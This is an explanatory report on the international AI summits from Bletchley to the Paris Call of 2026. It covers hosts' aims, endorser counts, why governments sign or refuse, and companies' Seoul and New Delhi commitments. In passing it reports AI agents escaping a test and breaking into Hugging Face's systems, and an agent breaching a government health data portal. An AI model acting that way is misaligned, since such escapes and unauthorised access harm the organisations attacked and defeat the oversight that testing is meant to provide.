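# Governments, companies, researchers and security agencies at international AI summits: what each wants and what becomes of their agreements

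## What are the international AI summits, and who takes part?

International AI summits are meetings at which heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers try to agree on how to govern the most capable AI systems. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since then, and the next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Older bodies also discuss AI governance: the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that meets with the European Union; the G20, which adds large economies such as China, India and Brazil; and the United Nations. Neither the summits nor these bodies pass laws that AI companies must obey. They produce texts whose effect depends on what governments and companies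 do with them at home.

Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A declaration is a joint text in which governments state aims, and it creates no legal duty. Governments can also acknowledge a text without endorsing it. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) reported that countries at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi adopted the main declaration but only "took note" of a voluntary, non-binding charter on access to basic AI resources.

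A voluntary commitment is a public promise, usually by a company, that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The latest such text is the Paris Call of November 2026. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its content but expected it to fail because it provides no regulators to follow it up.

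An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced models. The United States and Britain announced the first two at Bletchley. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that by the Seoul summit six months later, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own, and the EU had suggested that its AI Office would do the same job. Several institutes later dropped the word "safety" from their names. The institutes' joint work is mostly practical. For example, under the *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, the two countries agreed to share testing expertise, lend each other staff and pool computing resources. The institutes cooperate through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

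### The forums since 2023

| Date | Forum | Host | Main text or event | Endorsers, with date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From May 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process | Japan, as G7 president in 2023 | Code of conduct for AI developers | G7 leaders |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration, with a statement of intent on a network of AI institutes; separate Seoul commitments by companies | 10 countries and the EU |
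| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (12 February 2025); 61 in some press reports |
| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and international organisations (21 February 2026) |
| 17 June 2026 | G7 summit, Evian | France | Working lunch on AI with business leaders | – |
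| July 2026 | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | United Nations | First meeting of the Dialogue | – |
| 23 September 2026 | UN Security Council meeting, New York | France, as convener and chair | Briefings by a researcher and three company heads | – |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris meeting | France | Paris Call for AI safety and security | 6 governments, 10 companies and 4 civil society bodies (9 November 2026); 9 governments and 9 companies (10 November 2026) |
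| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 leaders' meeting, Miami | United States | Still to come; AI is on the agenda | – |

Counts of a summit statement's endorsers vary by date and source. For Paris 2025, the copy published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CNW (2025), a press-release wire, carried the same list on 12 February. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* also gave 58, while Digi24's *Zeci de țări au semnat, la Paris, acordul pentru o inteligență artificială*, a Romanian report, gave 61. A likely source of the higher figure is a list like the one in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, whose sixty-first line is the European Commission. That list includes Estonia twice, as well as UNESCO and the UN. Without the repeat and the organisations, it has 57 countries; the Canadian copy also includes Cambodia, which brings its total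 to 58.

New Delhi's 88 includes international organisations as well as countries, so comparing it with Bletchley's 28 does not show that support tripled. A long list may also lack the states that matter most. The United States refused to sign in Paris in 2025. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported in November 2026 that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call.

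Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as endorsers of the Paris Call on 9 November, when the statement was still open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch page omitted Sakana AI, one of the ten companies on the Canadian page, which may reflect a withdrawal or a clerical error.

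### How a summit text comes about

The host's officials name the event, set the agenda, send the invitations and write the opening draft. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) described the series from Bletchley to Paris as improvised and urged organisers to give it a more formal structure. The questions they examined included who hosts, what form a secretariat takes and how organisers choose participants. Each host has wide latitude while those questions remain open.

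The American presidency of the G20 shows how much control a host can have over a summit's guest list, agenda and venue. When the presidency began in December 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that South Africa would not be invited to any G20 meeting during the year and that Poland would be, Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20* reported. The United States also cut the G20's working groups from sixteen to four and built the agenda around deregulation, energy and technology, including AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The leaders will meet at Trump National Doral, a resort that President Trump's family owns, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026).

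Leaders leave the bargaining between the first draft and the summit to personal representatives, whom diplomats call sherpas. The G20's sherpas were scheduled to hold their first meeting on 15 and 16 December 2025, a year before the leaders' meeting. The Bletchley and Seoul summits were only six months apart, so the negotiators there had far less time.

Governments negotiate most of the wording in private, but a draft of the 2025 Paris statement leaked. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that the draft was widely discussed on the first morning and that he found it vague and without firm commitments. Later that day, *The Times* reported that the United States had demanded no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement leaves out existential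 risk, but it welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use and cites UN resolutions by name. If the report was right, the United States got one of its three demands. Neither the United States nor Britain signed. Britain complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security. A government that dislikes a draft can negotiate changes or refuse to sign, and the threat of refusing gives it more bargaining power.

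Companies have joined summit agreements in two ways. At Seoul they signed their own text, the Seoul commitments, alongside the governments' declaration. At the Paris meeting of November 2026 they signed the same document as the governments, with some promises for "policy makers" and others for "developers". ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the French presidency presented this as the first declaration to gather commitments from companies in the sector for a coordinated international response. Companies had already made promises at Seoul two and a half years earlier, so the Paris declaration is new mainly because companies and governments signed it together.

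Researchers contribute a report assessing the science of frontier AI, written by an expert panel that participants at the Bletchley summit set up. The panel published an interim version as the Seoul summit opened and a full version before the Paris summit. The report gives negotiators a common account of the risks, but they don't have to use it. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers in Paris relegated discussion of it to a back room.

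The wording of the signed Paris Call differs between copies. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government's copy include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian copy does not.

### Who gets into which room

The Seoul summit had two main sessions with different guest lists. On 21 May 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, chaired a meeting of leaders by video. A few company representatives joined them and described the safety measures their companies had taken since Bletchley. On 22 May digital ministers met in person in Seoul. According to CSIS, the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, following the practice at Bletchley. Chinese officials could therefore discuss frontier AI with their counterparts but took no part in the session where leaders adopted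 the Seoul Declaration. On the second day the South Korean foreign ministry also ran an AI Global Forum at the same site, with mostly the same people.

Organisers can also exclude a subject from a summit even when its advocates have come to the host city. Participants from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit in 2025, but the presentations on security threats and companies' safety policies took place in hotels around the city, where the groups involved had hastily booked space.

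G7 meetings are smaller, and the host decides which outsiders come. For the Evian summit, the University of Toronto (2026) lists Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as partner countries and Qatar, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates as further guests. Business leaders came to a working lunch on the "safe, fast and efficient deployment" of AI. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that G7 digital ministers, meeting separately in Paris during the same presidency, agreed a statement covering secure AI and openness.

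The meeting of 9 November 2026 grew out of the Evian lunch and had about 50 participants, many on video. Leaders of eight countries joined President Emmanuel Macron of France, along with executives of seven companies and officials from the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States sent its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who took part, but his government did not sign the declaration. The EU has the most extensive AI law of any participant's region, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that no EU official was on the participant list.

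### The two United Nations forums

The host of an AI summit chooses whom to invite, whereas the UN General Assembly includes all 193 member states. In the Global Digital Compact, a General Assembly agreement, governments promised to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments at the 2025 Paris summit repeated the promise. The Assembly created the panel later that year, according to *AI leaders to brief UN* in The Straits Times, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. There, Albert Rösti, the Swiss environment minister, asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside states.

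The UN Security Council has fifteen members and a mandate to maintain international peace and security. It first discussed AI in 2023, and again in 2024. France convened the meeting of 23 September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. A European diplomat told reporters that the aim was to show how losing control of AI could affect states' security.

Outsiders may brief the Council but cannot vote. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was due to speak first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and then, remotely, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Delangue used his time to describe the defence, as The Business Times' *AI leaders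 warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported.

When the members spoke next, Britain and France wanted governments to do more, and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed any global regulator and said that such bodies should share best practices. A day earlier, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* also reported. That same day, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, proposed exploring an international institution to set standards and enable verification, according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*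 (2026).

### What each group can do

Governments hold the formal powers at the summits. The host government sets the agenda and writes the first draft of the agreement. The other governments negotiate the text, then sign it or refuse.

Companies do not vote on declarations, but they built the models and know things about them that no government can learn without their help. Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate", which leaves them considerable room to decide when testing is appropriate.

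Researchers can supply evidence, and can lend their credibility to a text or withhold it. Their roles sometimes overlap with those of other groups. Bengio briefed the Security Council as a leader of the UN's scientific panel, co-wrote a paper with Velasco and colleagues on how to run the summits, and signed the Paris Call on behalf of LawZero, a civil society organisation. Canada is also putting $150 million into his work on safer AI.

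Security agencies (intelligence services, cyber defence bodies and, in part, the AI institutes) rarely sign the summit agreements. They can test models, advise their governments on what to refuse, and keep what they learn secret. Signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations, but the text does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive.

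Civil society organisations have the least to bargain with because they don't control the models or the invitations. They can publish, lobby and sometimes sign. Four were on the Canadian list of 9 November: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute. The list the Dutch government published the next day includes only governments and companies.

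## What do governments want from a summit?

A government that hosts a summit has more at stake than one that only attends, because it has put money and prestige into the event and needs a success that voters and investors will notice. A visiting government has put in little, so it can consider what problems signing would cause at home and whether anyone would mind if it refused. Governments seldom state such motives outright, so the best evidence is usually their timing, spending and conduct. Britain has been both host and visitor. It held the first summit in November 2023 and refused to sign at the third, fifteen months later.

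### What the hosts were after

When Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Three months earlier, his government had published a white paper that put growth first and called it premature to regulate the models behind systems such as ChatGPT. In between, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), prominent researchers signed two public warnings about advanced AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. A House of Lords committee had proposed something similar in 2018.

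Hosting a summit suited Britain, which, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, lacks the direct influence of the United States over the AI industry, the market power of the EU and the economic weight of China. A summit costs little by comparison. Sunak also hoped that technology companies would help with weak productivity growth, so a law that might drive them away had little appeal. In a speech shortly before the summit, he said that developers should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The new testing institute let him hold both positions because it could examine models without a new law. It grew out of a £100 million taskforce that his government had first set up to build national AI capability.

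Some critics also saw a personal motive. Readly's *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?* (2023) described the event as Sunak's attempt to establish Britain as a major player in AI and to secure himself a political legacy. Either motive would have produced much the same summit, so we cannot tell from the event which mattered more. The United States issued an executive order on AI just before the summit and used the Bletchley meeting to announce its own institute, which some observers took as an attempt to upstage the host. Fortune (2023) doubted that anyone had lost, since the British and American institutes planned to work together.

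France had a wider programme for the Paris summit in February 2025. A month before the summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues listed its five tracks in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust (which included safety), and global governance. France had invited about 90 countries, compared with about 30 governments at Seoul. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) interpreted the programme as emphasising access to AI and a share in its benefits.

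Investment announced at the Paris summit came to $300 billion, according to *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA. The paper credits France with steering the summit series away from safety and towards economic opportunity, and reports strong criticism of AI monopolies in Paris. That criticism suited France, because the dominant companies are American and a French company, Mistral, sells an alternative. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the commercial case in New Delhi a year later, when he said that every government and hospital using AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button".

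India wanted to show that AI could serve poorer countries and that India was a good place to build it. Its 2018 national strategy used the slogan "AI for All", and as co-chair of the Paris summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had asked for equitable access for the Global South. The New Delhi summit was open to the public, and 300,000 people came. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's electronics ministry, called this openness a deliberate effort to democratise the event, according to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank.

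Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Two Indian conglomerates promised $210 billion between them, but Reliance will spread its $110 billion over seven years and Adani will invest its $100 billion by 2035. Microsoft's $50 billion by 2030 is for the whole Global South. The pledges therefore don't establish the minister's two-year figure, and some of the money would probably have come without a summit.

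A host can also keep awkward subjects out of the discussion. India has a vast technology workforce, and AI coding tools may threaten many of its jobs. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that speakers hardly mentioned this threat, although several companies that sell such tools had sent their chief executives.

The name of the event changed with the hosts. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments agreed to cooperate through "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later host used that name. South Korea called its meeting the AI Seoul Summit and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, with some emphasis on low-power AI chips, which South Korean chipmakers would want to sell. France chose "action", which suited a programme of projects and investment. India chose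 "impact" and put development first, and Brookings judged that the summit was by then "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

### Why governments sign or refuse

| Text | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign; attended only the ministers' meeting |
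| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Had not signed by 10 November | Signed by 10 November | Had not signed by 10 November |

The United States gave no official explanation for its refusal in Paris, according to MP-IDSA. The usual account relies on Vice President J.D. Vance's speech there, in which he spoke of "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could stifle the industry. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI, calling it an obstacle to American leadership. The Paris statement could not have regulated anyone, so the United States more likely objected to the topics it covered and the institutions it endorsed. That would fit the three demands that *The Times* reported.

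Britain gave its complaints about global governance and national security as its reasons. MP-IDSA suggests that it also did not want to antagonise the United States. Britain's domestic policy offers some support for this. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but put forward no bill, and Ritchie and colleagues say it may have feared losing investment, particularly from America. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that some of the companies he dealt with were outspending the British state on innovation, and that he had to approach them with "a sense of statecraft".

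Britain's later decisions are mixed evidence on whether it was following the United States when it declined to sign the Paris statement. It signed the New Delhi Declaration once the United States was willing to sign too, although that text contains even less on national security than the Paris statement. The official explanation for Paris therefore looks incomplete. But in November 2026 Britain joined the Paris Call, a text about safety and security, without the United States, which a government that only followed Washington would not have done.

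The American signature in New Delhi is the more surprising one, because Michael Kratsios told the same summit that "We totally reject global governance of AI". The wording of the text explains much of this. The full version, which Bhavsar (2026) reproduces in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and in it governments merely "take note" of seven separate initiatives and documents. It refers to national sovereignty and national laws, and endorses "industry-led voluntary measures". It never mentions "safety", "risk" or the United Nations. Its passage on AI's demand for energy and natural resources calls only for efficiency. Of the three demands reported from Paris, Washington got two in New Delhi, up from one previously.

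Brookings reads the signature as evidence that the Trump administration will accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. The administration also had other interests to pursue in the city. Kratsios was promoting a programme to export American chips, cloud services and models, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit. Signing had no drawback for the administration, while refusing would have embarrassed India, which Washington was courting.

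China was nearly absent from New Delhi, partly because the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year and because India is its strategic rival, but it endorsed the declaration. Its emphasis on access and sovereignty matches what Chinese officials say elsewhere. Nolan reported that China and the United States together control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and both had an interest in a declaration that avoids that subject. At least one of them would probably have refused to endorse a text that called on them to share computing power.

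### What China seeks

Chinese officials ask for common rules and a share in writing them. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quoted Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying that AI must remain under human control and that countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

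In November 2025 the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, issued a longer Chinese statement of the case. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) proposed a system centred on the United Nations and mentioned China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. They also objected to export controls and "technological blockades", which they think have failed to stop the spread of AI and have left less room for cooperation. The report is not a government text. One of its two leaders works at Cambridge, and its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several state research bodies. It does show that China's AI establishment connects export controls with safety, since a country that cannot buy the best chips has reason to ask whether the rules protect everyone or only the country ahead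 in AI.

Membership matters to China as well. Dennis and colleagues note that China does not regard the Western-led G7 and OECD as legitimate places to discuss global governance. Outside the UN, they add, the summit series was the only AI forum of which China considered itself a founding member. Britain was cautious about including China. Hardliners in Sunak's party did not want it invited at all, while his team thought an agreement without China would mean much less. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, welcomed China's attendance but said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions.

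At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so these partnerships would be more useful to China in a UN system than at a summit whose host chooses the guests.

Chinese scientists do not always agree with their government about how strict measures against existential risk should be. Fortune reported that several of the Chinese academics at Bletchley had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than the declaration contained.

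### What countries without frontier developers seek

Most governments at a summit have no frontier company to promote or restrain. They worry that they will pay for AI and depend on it without having a say in it. According to MP-IDSA, 125 countries co-sponsored a resolution on safe AI that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, and over 140 co-sponsored a later one that year on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The difference is small, but African and South-East Asian governments have also made building capacity a priority in their own plans. Much of the Smart Africa Alliance's 2021 blueprint is about infrastructure, skills and faster adoption, and the strategy of ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, concentrates on the digital economy.

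Richer "middle powers" such as Canada and the European states worry more about being cut off. Trump's threats to take Greenland made them doubt that American suppliers would stay reliable. Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that a country which distrusts its partner should be "preparing Plan B". Kratsios answered in New Delhi that these countries could have "strategic autonomy" by building on American technology, but dependence on that technology is what worries them. A report by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, concluded that most countries could not build every layer of AI for themselves. It advised them to find out where they depend on others, use several suppliers and insist on common standards.

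These governments have little to bargain with. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Perrigo that almost all frontier development happens in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so nothing forces those two countries to listen. Delegates who had hoped the New Delhi summit would produce a real coalition of middle powers left disappointed. The governments got the non-binding charter on access to AI resources, and companies made voluntary promises about data on AI use and about testing in more languages. The 20 countries that proposed exploring an international institution in September 2026 came closer to a coalition, though neither superpower backed the proposal.

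### Why Washington and Beijing talk separately

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 brought AI into what Fudan University (2026) called a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. US and Chinese economic officials later met in New York and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, on 25 and 26 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

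Recent accidents had given the American and Chinese governments a practical reason to talk. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the American state, and vice versa. A direct phone line might help in such an emergency, but a declaration with 88 signatories would not. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the talks should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control and allow each side to alert the other, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also wanted to discuss how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups, which the two governments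 could hardly discuss frankly in front of 86 others.

The arrangement also suits both governments politically, since Washington gets talks without a global regulator and Beijing gets recognition as an equal. Guo could call the dialogue an "important pathway" to global governance in the same answer in which he asked for a central UN role. Trade also helped, because both leaders needed things to announce. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that the dialogue was one item in an eight-point package that included a $30 billion arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts. Commentators on each side gave accounts that favour their own country. Chinese commentators, according to Asia Times, said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing the race. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, believes the United States is ahead and China is close enough to think it can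 catch up.

The American and Chinese governments did not agree on what to call the subject. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match almost phrase for phrase except that the American one has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI".

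A later disagreement, over what Trump and Xi agreed when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, could matter more. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In Xinhua's version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carried, Xi said more generally that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Until Beijing confirms the military part, the only source for it is Bessent, an American minister.

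Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could be of much use, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

### Ministers and officials

The politicians who open a summit and the officials who prepare it work to different deadlines. A minister needs something to announce while the press is still there. Vaishnaw called the New Delhi summit "a grand success on many fronts" on Friday 20 February, a day before his government published the declaration. Officials have to work with the text after the minister leaves office, so they need wording that a successor will not feel obliged to disown.

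The organisers' list of aims for Bletchley served both needs. Matt Clifford, who led the preparations from the prime minister's office, published it in September 2023, and *On the UK Summit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarised it. The first aim was a shared understanding of frontier risks and the last was to showcase the good that safe AI could do. A declaration and a good speech could meet both. The three aims between them were a forward process for international collaboration, measures that organisations should take, and areas for joint work on safety, all of which needed staff, money and later meetings. Clifford was a political appointee, so the difference lies in the job more than in the person. He also worked across governments, since the Labour government that replaced Sunak's asked him to write its plan for AI and growth.

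Much of the forward process outlasted Sunak, who lost office in July 2024. The next two hosts had already been lined up at Bletchley, and the institute and the expert report continued under Labour. Sunak's government had commissioned the report to assess danger, but in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the Labour minister Kanishka Narayan presented it as a way to build trust, enable adoption and deliver "prosperity for all". He could keep the report because he could describe it in terms of his own government's priorities.

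France had to engage China early for the Paris summit because Chinese ministries need longer notice than most, according to Dennis and colleagues. Macron and Xi issued a joint declaration on AI governance in May 2024, nine months before the summit, and Anne Bouverot and other members of the summit's leadership team travelled to Beijing that November. Dennis and colleagues also advised the organisers that, with a new US president about to take office, securing existing commitments might matter more than seeking stronger ones.

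### Does the host decide the agenda?

The summits' theme changed from safety to action to impact, apparently because the three hosts had different interests. Another possible explanation is that fear of AI peaked in 2023, and then governments changed, investment grew and every country became more interested in growth at about the same time. If so, a summit in London in 2025 would have looked much like the one in Paris.

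The timing is evidence against the simplest version of the rival explanation, that new leaders widened the agenda. South Korea added innovation and inclusion in May 2024, when Joe Biden and Sunak were both still in office. France had settled its five tracks and long guest list before Trump took power in January 2025, so his return can explain the American refusal to sign but not the programme. India's interest in wide access went back even further.

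Britain's history is evidence against this. Sunak's government moved from a growth policy to a safety summit between March and June 2023. The country's economic interests can't have changed much in those three months, but public alarm about AI had grown. Under Labour the emphasis moved back towards growth, although by then Britain was no longer the host and had no summit to promote.

France is the closest thing to an experiment, because it held both the Paris summit in February 2025 and the Paris meeting in November 2026 under the same president. The summit dealt with safety inside one of its five tracks, while the later meeting produced the Paris Call, a declaration named for safety and security. Between the two, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and the French government changed its focus. The comparison is imperfect, because the second meeting was much smaller and France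 may have wanted different things by then. Still, a fixed national interest in investment and European industry would not have led to the Paris Call.

The host has the most influence over a summit's programme, guest list and name. Events and elections have more effect on who signs and how much attention safety gets, and they also affect which countries want to host. Velasco and colleagues proposed keeping advanced AI as the core of every summit and leaving a second, wider track to the host. That would limit what a host could push aside, but it would not have persuaded the United States to sign in Paris.

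## What do AI companies gain by making promises?

A company takes a risk when it signs a voluntary commitment, even though no court can enforce it. Journalists, officials and the company's own staff can quote a published promise back at it, and one clause agreed at Seoul, taken literally, would oblige a company to abandon a model on which it had already spent a great deal. What a company gains depends partly on how strictly the promise binds it, so this section begins with the wording.

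### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East, Europe and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish, before the Paris summit, a safety framework that states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, classes the text as a private-sector proposal that is "not yet enacted" in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

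The text has eight numbered paragraphs. The first five cover risk management, the sixth covers accountability inside the company, and the last two cover openness.

| Paragraph | What the company promises | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment | Assessment before and during training, and the use of outside evaluations, only "as appropriate" |
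| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and to check whether a model has crossed them | The company sets the thresholds; risks count only "unless adequately mitigated"; its home government has a say "as appropriate" |
| III | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds | The choice of safeguards |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risks below it | The company goes ahead if "they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough; the promise to stop applies "in the extreme" |
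| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | The amount |
| VI | To assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" | What is sufficient |
| VII | To publish how it carries out the first six paragraphs | It may withhold what would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models and its framework | "How, if at all" |

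Paragraph IV is the strongest promise that companies have made at any of the summits. But the promise depends on where the threshold lies, how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are good enough, and the text lets the company decide all three. A company that never wants to stop can set a high threshold or take a generous view of its own safeguards. The opening passage also allows a company's approach to "evolve" as long as the company publishes the change and the reasons.

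Companies have some leeway even over which models their promises cover. At Seoul, "frontier AI" meant only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. A company slightly behind the leaders could argue that its model does not qualify.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended loosely worded promises by comparing them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds the faults. He argued that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, and that waiting for it would mean tolerating the risk in the meantime. He advised critics to worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the questions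 they have left open. (Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.) This is a fair answer to the complaint that the thresholds are vague, since nobody knew in 2024 how to write precise ones. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the company judges itself, because a company can loosen its framework as easily as tighten it, and only an outsider has no stake in which it does.

### The New Delhi commitments

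The companies' next set of summit promises was much narrower, in keeping with the summits' turn towards "impact" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026, they made only two undertakings. The first was to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems. The second, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", was to test models in more languages and in the settings where people will use them. The Indian participants included Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

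India's electronics ministry wanted the first undertaking to supply evidence on jobs, skills and productivity and to help governments "craft informed strategies", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* noted that companies remain free to choose their tools and evaluation methods.

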